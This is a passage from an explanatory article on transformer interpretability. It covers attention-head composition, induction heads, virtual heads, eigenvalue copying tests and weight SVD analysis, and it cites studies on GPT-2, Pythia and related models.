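| "at" | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

The head promotes "keep in bay" as strongly as "keep in mind". No choice of numbers can fix this, because for a given earlier token, the head's additions are always a column of attention weights times a row of OV entries. If the head promotes both "in mind" and "at bay", it must also promote "in bay" and "at mind".

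Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and found them often, though they did not measure how much they hurt the model's predictions. The harm may be small. Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 20, which matters little if the direct path has already made "bay" extremely unlikely after "in". Two heads could also separate the phrases, with one attending to "keep" from "in" and the other from "at".

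### Skip-trigrams compete

Reading skip-trigrams off the tables has another problem. Softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among the source tokens, so whether "A ... B" promotes C depends on what else is in the text.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) measured this in GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each head's output into features, then tried to predict from earlier and current features when each output feature would be active. About 100 rules of the skip-trigram kind described a majority of features well, although they worked less well in later layers. In the first layer, over a quarter of the features also had what they call an absence rule, in which another token draws attention away and suppresses the feature. For example, one feature responds to "com" after "://", but much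 less if "twitter" appears in the text. Inserting the distracting token into other texts lowered the features' activity, and inserting more copies lowered it further. They also found a few features that depend on how often a word occurs, such as one that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and includes MLPs, but its first attention layer reads the token embeddings directly, as a one-layer model does. So skip-trigrams are a good first description of such a layer, though there are likely to be exceptions that can't be seen in any single entry in the tables.

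A small model can use these interactions. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on sequences like "John Mary John", where the answer is the name that appeared only once. A model with one head gave each name about 50% probability, while a model with two heads was always right. One of the two heads adds both names to the output, and the other adds the difference between the right name and the wrong one, so the wrong name cancels out.

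Adhikari argues that skip-trigrams could not solve this task, which is true only if they ignore position. The right name occurs once, the wrong one twice and the other four names in the vocabulary not at all. If every occurrence changes a name's score by the same amount, the right name cannot score higher than both the wrong name and the absent ones. Skip-trigrams that take position into account could solve the task by adding to the scores of the first two names and subtracting from the score of the third. Position seems to matter, since a model trained without positional information got only about 70% right.

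### A test for copying

There are billions of entries to look through, so a single number that indicates whether a head copies would be useful. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the expanded OV table M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector v of M, which here is a weighted combination of tokens, satisfies Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, the combination might be a group of plural words that make one another more likely.

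A common summary is Σλ / Σ|λ|, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Computing it does not require building the full 50,000 × 50,000 table. The products XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O gives the same answer.

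By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw in the tables. A high score is still not proof. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

| | Source: token 1 | Source: token 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Effect on token 2 | 3 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Yet attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit and raises token 2's. A token can lower its own logit despite the positive eigenvalues because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens promote themselves on average. The test also leaves out the QK table.

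### Is a one-layer model fully understood?

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression or a database, because they know what every number does and how to look up an answer, and no hidden algorithm remains to be found. But a model with 12 heads has 24 expanded tables, each with about 2.5 billion entries. Although the model has fewer than 80 million parameters, its tables have about 60 billion entries in total, far too many for anyone to keep in mind.

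Individual entries in the QK table are also harder to interpret than they look, because scores in different rows are not directly comparable. Adding the same number to every score for one destination token doesn't change its attention weights after softmax.

The expanded tables may have shorter descriptions. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives formulas for the weights of attention-based models from how training changes them. The formulas combine three simpler tables that record which tokens follow each other, which are interchangeable, and which tend to occur in the same longer contexts. The formulas closely matched the weights of a transformer trained on natural language, even beyond the early stage of training that the theory was designed for. If this holds more widely, ordinary statistics of the training text would explain much of the expanded tables.

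### Proving what a one-layer model does

We can also judge an explanation by what it lets us prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

Path expansion shows how they do it. In the QK table, the score rises steadily with the source number regardless of the destination, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it. The OV table copies the attended number. The direct path contributes almost nothing.

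Gross and colleagues then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some value. The less of the model's computation a proof has to repeat, the more it has to rely on an explanation:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the split into paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

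The first proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. The second uses only the path expansion and the fact that attention takes an average. If the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of those inputs, so the proof checks only the simpler ones. The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

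The third proof replaces parts of the tables with the simple patterns described above and assumes that everything left over reduces accuracy as much as possible. The models are as accurate as before, so the lower guarantee reflects what the explanation leaves out. For example, Gross and colleagues could not find a shortcut for the OV table and had to multiply it out in full. They also tried simplifying the embedding, query and key matrices separately, but assuming the worst about how the errors combine made the bound useless, although the actual errors were tiny.

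*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, because a good explanation makes it possible to prove a high guarantee with little computation. By that standard, even these models, whose tables have just 4,096 entries each, are only partly understood.

### What one layer cannot do

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends on the tokens at those positions and on where they are, but not on the token just before the source. A head therefore cannot directly find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The " Ralph" example avoids this limitation only because the complete name is a single token.

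In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to predict what followed the last occurrence of a token. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough when the model has to match several preceding tokens instead of one, no matter how many.

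## What becomes possible when attention heads feed into each other?

Two layers of attention can do things that one layer cannot because the second layer's heads read a residual stream that the first layer's heads have already written to. A first-layer head can therefore affect where a second-layer head attends, or what information it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a two-layer model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

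### Multiplying out two layers

Let g stand for a head in the first layer and h for a head in the second. Ignoring layer normalization again, the logits of an attention-only model are

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id + Σ_g A^g ⊗ W_OV^g) (Id ⊗ W_E) t

Multiplying out the brackets gives these terms:

| Path | Form of the term | Number, with 12 heads per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
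| Through one head in either layer | A^g ⊗ W_U W_OV^g W_E, and the same with h | 24 |
| Through a head in each layer | A^h A^g ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E | 144 |

At each layer, a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or bypasses them all. With 13 options per layer, two layers have 13² = 169 paths, and twelve would have 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues note that *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) had already derived this structure in a study of what deep attention networks can express.

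### Virtual attention heads

The 144 terms in the last row come from V-composition, in which an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's values. Each term has the same form as a single head's term, with attention pattern A^h A^g and OV matrix W_OV^h W_OV^g. Elhage and colleagues call each combination a virtual attention head.

To get the virtual head's attention weight from position i to position j, we multiply the weights along each two-step route and add up the routes:

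(A^h A^g)_ij = Σ_m A^h_im A^g_mj

Suppose head h, at position 5, gives weight 0.7 to position 4 and 0.3 to position 2. In the layer below, head g at position 4 attends only to position 1, while at position 2 it divides its attention equally between positions 1 and 2. The virtual head formed by g and h has a weight from position 5 to position 1 of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 goes to position 2. Position 5 therefore receives information from position 1 even though h does not attend to position 1.

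If two heads each attend to the previous token, the virtual head they form attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, possibly because virtual heads already do this. A head that finds the subject of a clause could also combine with one that finds the previous clause, forming a virtual head that finds the previous clause's subject.

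Virtual heads are also numerous. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, 9,504 virtual heads made of two heads and 380,160 made of three. An ordinary head uses a whole attention pattern and perhaps 64 dimensions, which is a lot for a small job such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense. For these reasons, Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads could be important in large models.

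### Changing where a later head looks

The other two kinds of composition affect the attention patterns, which the formula for the logits takes as given. To see them, we have to expand the second layer's attention scores. After the first layer, the stream at position i is

x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_g Σ_m A^g_im W_OV^g W_E t_m

and head h gives source j the score s_ij = x_i^T W_QK^h x_j. Both x_i and x_j are sums of 13 parts, so the score has 169 terms. One depends only on the tokens at i and j, as in a one-layer model. In 12 terms, a first-layer head has contributed to the query, which is Q-composition. In another 12, a first-layer head has contributed to the key, which is K-composition. The remaining 144 involve both.

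In V-composition, one head moves information and a later head moves it again, so we can treat the pair as a single head. We can't do this with Q- and K-composition. They give the later head information about a position beyond the identity of its token.

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, provide a simple case of Q-composition. The position to be filled contains only a mask token, so its query cannot reflect the surrounding words until an earlier head brings in information about them. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) splits the attention scores of these models into the same kinds of terms.

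### Induction heads

In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, composition seemed to serve mainly to build what they called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "A B ... A", it predicts B.

Take the text A B C D A. The first layer contains a previous-token head, which attends one position back and writes what it finds there into its own subspace of the stream:

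| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes | Score from the final A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | nothing useful | 0 |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | 6 |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | 0 |
| 4 | D | "preceded by C" | 0 |
| 5 | A | "preceded by D" | 0 |

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at position 5 comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the previous-token head's output. The query and key match only at position 2. With the scores in the table, softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or about 0.99. The head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, so B gets a higher logit.

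In the expanded score, this is the K-composition term

t_i^T M Σ_m A^g_jm t_m, where M = W_E^T W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E

If head g attends entirely to the previous token, the sum is t_(j−1), and the term is the entry of M for the current token and the token before the source. The later head therefore needs M to have large entries where these two tokens are the same. These entries don't depend on which token came after A, so the same head works for any pair of tokens.

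*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points out that a virtual head could not go from the second A to the first A and then to B. The first A would have to attend forward to B, which the causal mask in a language model prevents. K-composition avoids this problem by moving information about A forward to B before the second A appears.

Unlike the copying heads of a one-layer model, an induction head uses what followed earlier occurrences of the current token in the same text. If the token has not appeared before, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

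### Checking the explanation

An attention pattern on ordinary text could have many explanations, so Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually go together are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one.

The weights provide a second check. If the explanation is right, M should match tokens with themselves and the expanded OV table should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were near the maximum on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee either result, because a large M could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues and the selection didn't favor heads that copy.

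### Measuring composition, and a bug

To find the heads that compose, Elhage and colleagues calculated a composition score for each pair. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of W_QK^h takes its place, and for V-composition, W_OV^h does. They then subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shapes would typically get.

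For matrices of rank 1, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads. If the earlier head writes along (1, 2, 0) and the later head reads along (3, 1, 0), the score is 5 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.71. If the later head reads along (0, 0, 4) instead, the score is 0.

In the model that "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examines most closely, the scores originally suggested that a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, was responsible for all significant composition. But the code that computed the scores had a bug, which was discovered later. When computing the norm, it replaced XY with YX, a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, let X have a single 1 in row 1, column 1, and let Y have a single 1 in row 1, column 2. Then XY has a norm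 of 1, while YX is zero.

The faulty calculation measured how much the information the earlier head moves overlaps with what the later head's query reads. An induction head has to compare these two things, so its link to the previous-token head stood out and other composition did not show up. The corrected scores still showed that link, so the explanation of induction held, but they also showed that the model was more complicated than it had first appeared. Two of the induction heads use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, which suggests that they match on more than one token.

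### Do the virtual heads matter?

The scores showed no significant V-composition in this model. Still, 144 weak virtual heads could add up to something important, and nobody can switch off a virtual head directly, because it exists only in the expanded equation. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all of them at once:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone.
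3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Add the outputs saved in step 2, which the heads computed from the embeddings alone, and save the new outputs. The logits now include the single-head terms.
4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. This brings in the virtual heads made of two heads.

The change in loss from one run to the next shows how much each group of paths contributes. In a two-layer model, step 4 restores the full model. In a 12-layer model, 14 runs would separate the 23 trillion paths into 13 groups by the number of heads they pass through.

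The virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss, and the second layer's single-head terms looked most worth studying. The saved attention patterns still contain the full effect of Q- and K-composition, so the result is not evidence against either. The induction heads' contributions count as single-head terms even though their attention patterns depend on an earlier head.

Adhikari found that a one-layer model solves the "John Mary John" task by adding the outputs of two heads. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which solves the task differently. In the first layer, the third name attends more to whichever earlier name differs from it. The second layer's head then uses the information gathered at the third name's position.

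To test each kind of composition, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's query, key or value:

| Composition removed | Drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Q | about 100% |
| V | about 93.33% |
| K | about 26.67% |

Subtracting the first layer's output from the value input removes exactly the virtual-head term and leaves the attention pattern unchanged. The paper's abstract describes the composition as mainly involving queries and keys, but by these numbers the model depends on its virtual head almost as much as on Q-composition. A model with one head per layer and one task has few other ways to learn that task, so this result is little evidence of how often language models use virtual heads. It does show that virtual heads can't be dismissed as unimportant in general.

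### Induction heads in larger models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They couldn't work through the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head has to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and its output has to raise the attended token's logit.

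In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The change also made some predictions worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which comes after two uses of "Mrs Dursley".

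Something else that forms at the same time could explain the improvement, so they changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the modified models, each key mixes the keys of two neighboring positions:

new k_j = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_(j−1)

where σ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. A head can now match on the previous token without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change showed the improvement they had lacked before, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. Ablating the induction heads of small attention-only models removed almost all of this ability to use context. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations, and their evidence was mostly that the same things happened at the same time.

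"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes another way that some models build induction heads. GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, and the paper reports evidence that one head attends to an earlier copy of the current token and brings back its position. A later head uses that position in its query, through Q-composition, to attend to the token right after the earlier copy.

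Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most "in-context learning" in large models. The term can mean a lower loss on later tokens, but it often means learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two meanings in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Some heads score fairly high on the measures for both types, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed each group while sparing the top heads of the other.

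In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads hurt it substantially. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens in models above 345 million parameters, although less so as models grew. Induction heads may still help models develop function vector heads, since many function vector heads started out as induction heads during training and the reverse never happened. But Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis now looks much too broad as an explanation of how large models learn from examples in a prompt.

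The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated composition scores for every pair of heads in seven models. In GPT-2 small, one previous-token head had the highest K-composition score with each of the five induction heads. Wang also grouped the heads by their scores and replaced the outputs of the 30-head group containing the induction heads with their averages. This removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on the second copy of a random sequence, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the full mechanism involves more than the simplest pairs of heads.

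*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on an artificial induction test from 4.05% to zero, while ablating random heads gave 4.40%. This agrees with the proposed mechanism, but the starting accuracy was very low. In OLMoE, a model that routes tokens through different MLPs, ablating random heads alone cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%.

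K-composition has uses other than induction. Luger and colleagues were puzzled by a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head attended to "a" because its key picked up these features, not because of the token itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, consistent with this head's tendency to avoid attending between places that belong together.

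### Virtual heads at scale

Elhage and colleagues' guess that virtual heads matter more in large models has less support. Wang compared each pair's score with what randomly rotated matrices would give, and counted pairs at least two standard deviations above or below that level:

| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
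| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Most pairs have less V-composition than chance would produce, in both small and large models, and Wang leaves the reason open. Training seems to keep what one head writes separate from what most later heads move. But Pythia-6.9B has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, so the 31% with more V-composition than chance still amount to over 150,000 potential virtual heads. The scores don't measure how much information passes through a pair on real text, or how much the loss depends on it. Elhage and colleagues' procedure with saved attention patterns measures the effect on the loss directly, at least for attention-only models.

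A particular pair of heads may also be the wrong unit to look for. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer that breaks the layer's work into features, each of which can use any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They also found signs that some features are spread over heads in different layers. If so, one step of information movement could involve many virtual heads, each contributing a little.

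Attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features affect one another on a given text, can avoid listing virtual heads. In the version Jermyn and colleagues start from, the strength of a connection between two features sums over every path through the attention heads between them. This sum includes the effects of V-composition, but the graph doesn't show which heads were responsible.

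## What can be learned from the weights alone?

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each head's W_OV matrix has 589,824 entries, too many for a person to read. A composition score, on the other hand, reduces a pair of heads to one number. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives an intermediate level of detail by rewriting W_OV as at most 64 pairs of directions, ranked by strength. Computing it doesn't require running the model on any text.

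### Directions read and directions written

The SVD expresses any matrix as a sum

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

Each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ in the singular value decomposition takes the input's component along v_k, multiplies it by the singular value σ_k, and writes the result along u_k. The vectors u_k have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the vectors v_k. The singular values are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest.

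Take this matrix:

| | From coordinate 1 | From coordinate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To coordinate 1 | 0 | 3 |
| To coordinate 2 | 1 | 0 |

Its strongest term reads coordinate 2 and writes to coordinate 1, with a singular value of 3. The other term reads coordinate 1 and writes to coordinate 2, with a singular value of 1.

By contrast, the eigenvectors, which the matrix maps to multiples of themselves, are (√3, 1) and (√3, −1), with eigenvalues √3 and −√3. These don't show either route. If we delete the weaker term, both eigenvalues become 0, although the matrix still moves coordinate 2 into coordinate 1 as strongly as before.

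For W_OV, v_k is a direction the head reads at the source and u_k is a direction it writes at the destination. For W_QK, the head reads both:

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

The score is high when the destination's vector points along u_k and the source's vector points along v_k. These directions don't depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so one has to decompose them separately. The input matrix's right singular vectors v_k are directions in the residual stream, but its left singular vectors u_k are mixtures of neurons, which the nonlinear function generally doesn't preserve. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* nevertheless proposes decomposing MLP matrices this way as a less compute-intensive alternative to training sparse autoencoders.

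Singular vectors are not always well defined. If both singular values in the example were 1, any two reading directions at right angles would give a valid decomposition. When two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can rotate their vectors by a large angle. One should then interpret the plane they span rather than either vector alone.

### Copying as a map between features

The example helps explain why eigenvalues worked as a test for copying in small models. Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates the main types of head as maps between features. A feature X, such as "this token is Paris", has related features say(X), which makes the model output Paris, and prev(X), which records that the previous token was Paris.

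| Head | What it does with features |
| --- | --- |
| Copying head | OV circuit turns X into say(X) |
| Previous-token head | OV circuit turns X into prev(X) |
| Induction head | QK circuit matches X at the destination with prev(X) at the source; OV circuit turns the attended feature Y into say(Y) |

A matrix's eigenvalues can fail to reveal copying because X and say(X) can be different directions. Suppose that in the example coordinate 2 means "this is Paris" and coordinate 1 means "say Paris". The matrix copies Paris with a strength of 3, but its eigenvalues, √3 and −√3, add up to zero. The test in the original framework used W_U W_OV W_E instead. The embeddings stand for simple token features in the early layers, and the unembeddings stand for the matching say(X) features. The product is a table whose rows and columns refer to the same tokens. Copying puts large positive numbers on its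 diagonal, which tends to make the eigenvalues positive.

The same reasoning explains the positive eigenvalues found for induction heads, since combining an induction head's W_QK with a previous-token head's W_OV matches X with X. Olah offers this as a way of thinking and reports no new experiment, but the reasoning shows that an eigenvalue test is meaningful only when a matrix's inputs and outputs have matching labels.

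### Decoding weights into words

A direction in the stream is easier to interpret if we can translate it into tokens. Multiplying it by W_U gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens may have something in common. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this to all of a model's attention and MLP weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. For each head in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, they built tables of token pairs much like the expanded tables of a one-layer model.

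*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* gives examples of attention heads that seem to deal with gender, geography or parts of words, selected by hand from the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium. It also gives examples of MLP neurons whose input and output weights decode to similar topics, such as months or organs. These came from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output weights shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. The examples show that such weights exist, but not what a typical weight does.

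Two of their other tests don't depend on a person finding a theme in a list. In the first, they compared the MLP and attention weights of two BERT models trained from different random seeds. After translation into vocabulary scores, each layer mostly matched the layer with the same number in the other model. Without translation, the matches looked random. In the second, they translated the internal vectors of GPT-2 medium into those of a smaller GPT-2 they had trained to classify movie reviews. With no further training, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy with 3 of 11 random seeds. With the other 8, its accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Vocabulary scores therefore preserve some of what the vectors contain, but not reliably enough to replace them.

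Decoding a later layer's weights into tokens also assumes that the layer works on something close to tokens. But by then the stream contains what earlier layers have added, and much of that may not translate well into single tokens.

### How the first layer joins split words

The first attention layer doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are known exactly. In GPT-2, they are a token embedding plus a learned position embedding, rescaled by layer normalization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to study how GPT-2 small begins to reassemble words that its tokenizer has split.

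If the destination's input is e_i + p_i and the source's is e_j + p_j, where e is the token embedding and p is the position embedding, the attention score expands into four terms. One pairs token with token, one pairs position with position, and two pair a token with a position. GPT-2 also adds a constant to each query, which gives two more terms, one that depends only on the source's token and one that depends only on its position. The constant it adds to each key doesn't affect the attention pattern, because it changes all the scores in a row equally.

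The token-with-token term accounts for much of the matching. For "iens", the end of "sapiens", head 7 gives " sap" the highest score of all 50,257 tokens and "Al", as in "Aliens", the second highest. For " Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

These examples were also chosen, so Kamoda and colleagues checked every token against counts of adjacent tokens in a large collection of web text. They measured how well each head's scores distinguish tokens that often precede a given token from other tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while other heads scored as low as 0.29. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly matches a token with itself, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

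The position terms favor nearby tokens, so head 7 tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. On real text, its average attention closely matched the prediction from the position terms. For head 1, the position terms predicted attention spread over nearby tokens, but the head attended mostly to the current position because its token-with-token scores were much larger. The weights contained all the information needed to predict this, but one had to know which of the six terms would dominate.

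### Channels between heads

Later layers rarely allow such an exact account, but weights can still show which heads communicate. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that a "mover" head copies a name to the output, while "inhibition" heads steer its attention away from the repeated name.

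Composition scores didn't reliably rank pairs of heads known to interact above random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each earlier head's W_OV into its 64 singular terms and scored each term separately. One term of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its link to the mover head, 9.9. The other inhibition heads had similar outliers. A head that detects repeated tokens influenced the inhibition heads mainly through two of its terms. These connections use so few terms that they hardly affect a score for the whole matrix.

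To test whether the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the mover head attends to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the best-scoring term from one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7% to 14%. The difference averaged 0.7 with all the terms in place, about 0.3 when each inhibition head kept only its best-scoring term, and 0.04 when each kept only the term with the largest singular value. The size of a term's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its importance for another head.

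The channel seems to carry a name's position rather than the name itself. When Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its one writing direction, they could make the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. In a harder task, the model reads a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Setting three of these terms by hand raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. They chose the settings based on the right answer's position in the list, so the gain shows that the channel controls the model's choice but doesn't show that the model could have found the answer without help.

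The method also found no outlying term between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because an induction head has to recognize any token, which probably takes many directions. The method easily finds narrow channels, but finding broad ones requires a different measure.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads from. Let the columns of U be directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the first subspace, and let U' do the same for the second. The projection kernel is

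PK = ‖U^T U'‖²

where ‖ ‖ is again the Frobenius norm. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share exactly 10 directions and are otherwise at right angles, PK is 10. The composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, whereas PK counts every direction equally.

Even two random subspaces overlap, with an average PK of about d_head²/d, which for GPT-2 small is 64²/768, or 5.3. The standard deviation is only about 0.11, so a PK of 6 would be far above chance, even though the maximum is 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this as a strict significance test, because PK values were more spread out than predicted for random subspaces, even for the kinds of weights that came closest to the prediction.

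They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked whether heads with known roles in tasks like the John and Mary one came near the top. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads had known roles.

| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
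| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

The projection kernel did best for queries and keys, and it gave high scores to links between previous-token heads and induction heads. Procrustes similarity, a general method for comparing matrices, did better for values. In the ranking, a pair counts as a mistake if nobody has yet described its heads, so a measure may score worse for finding something new.

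### Why singular vectors might match features

The SVD always produces directions at right angles, whether or not the model uses them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when singular vectors should match the model's features. They trained a toy model with one attention head and 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend when one feature was at the destination and another was at the source, and its strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with these two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When the head had several pairs to detect, training also moved the relevant features to right angles, which let the SVD separate them.

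Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, a few terms should explain why a head prefers one token to the others. In Pythia-160M, on the John and Mary task, one to four terms typically accounted for the preference. That count slightly overstates the support for the theory, because terms can be negative, and a few large ones can reach the total while the rest cancel out. More convincing evidence comes from a control in which the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The contributions were then no longer concentrated in a few terms.

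Many of the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values. This can happen because a term's contribution also depends on the stream. A singular value of 0.1 contributes 40 if both stream vectors have a component of 20 along its directions, while a singular value of 5 contributes only 5 if both components are 1. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives another reason to examine the small singular values as well as the large ones. It compares the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with what random matrix theory predicts for untrained weights, and finds departures among both the largest and the smallest singular values. At both ends, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the model's activations.

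### Which connections does the model use?

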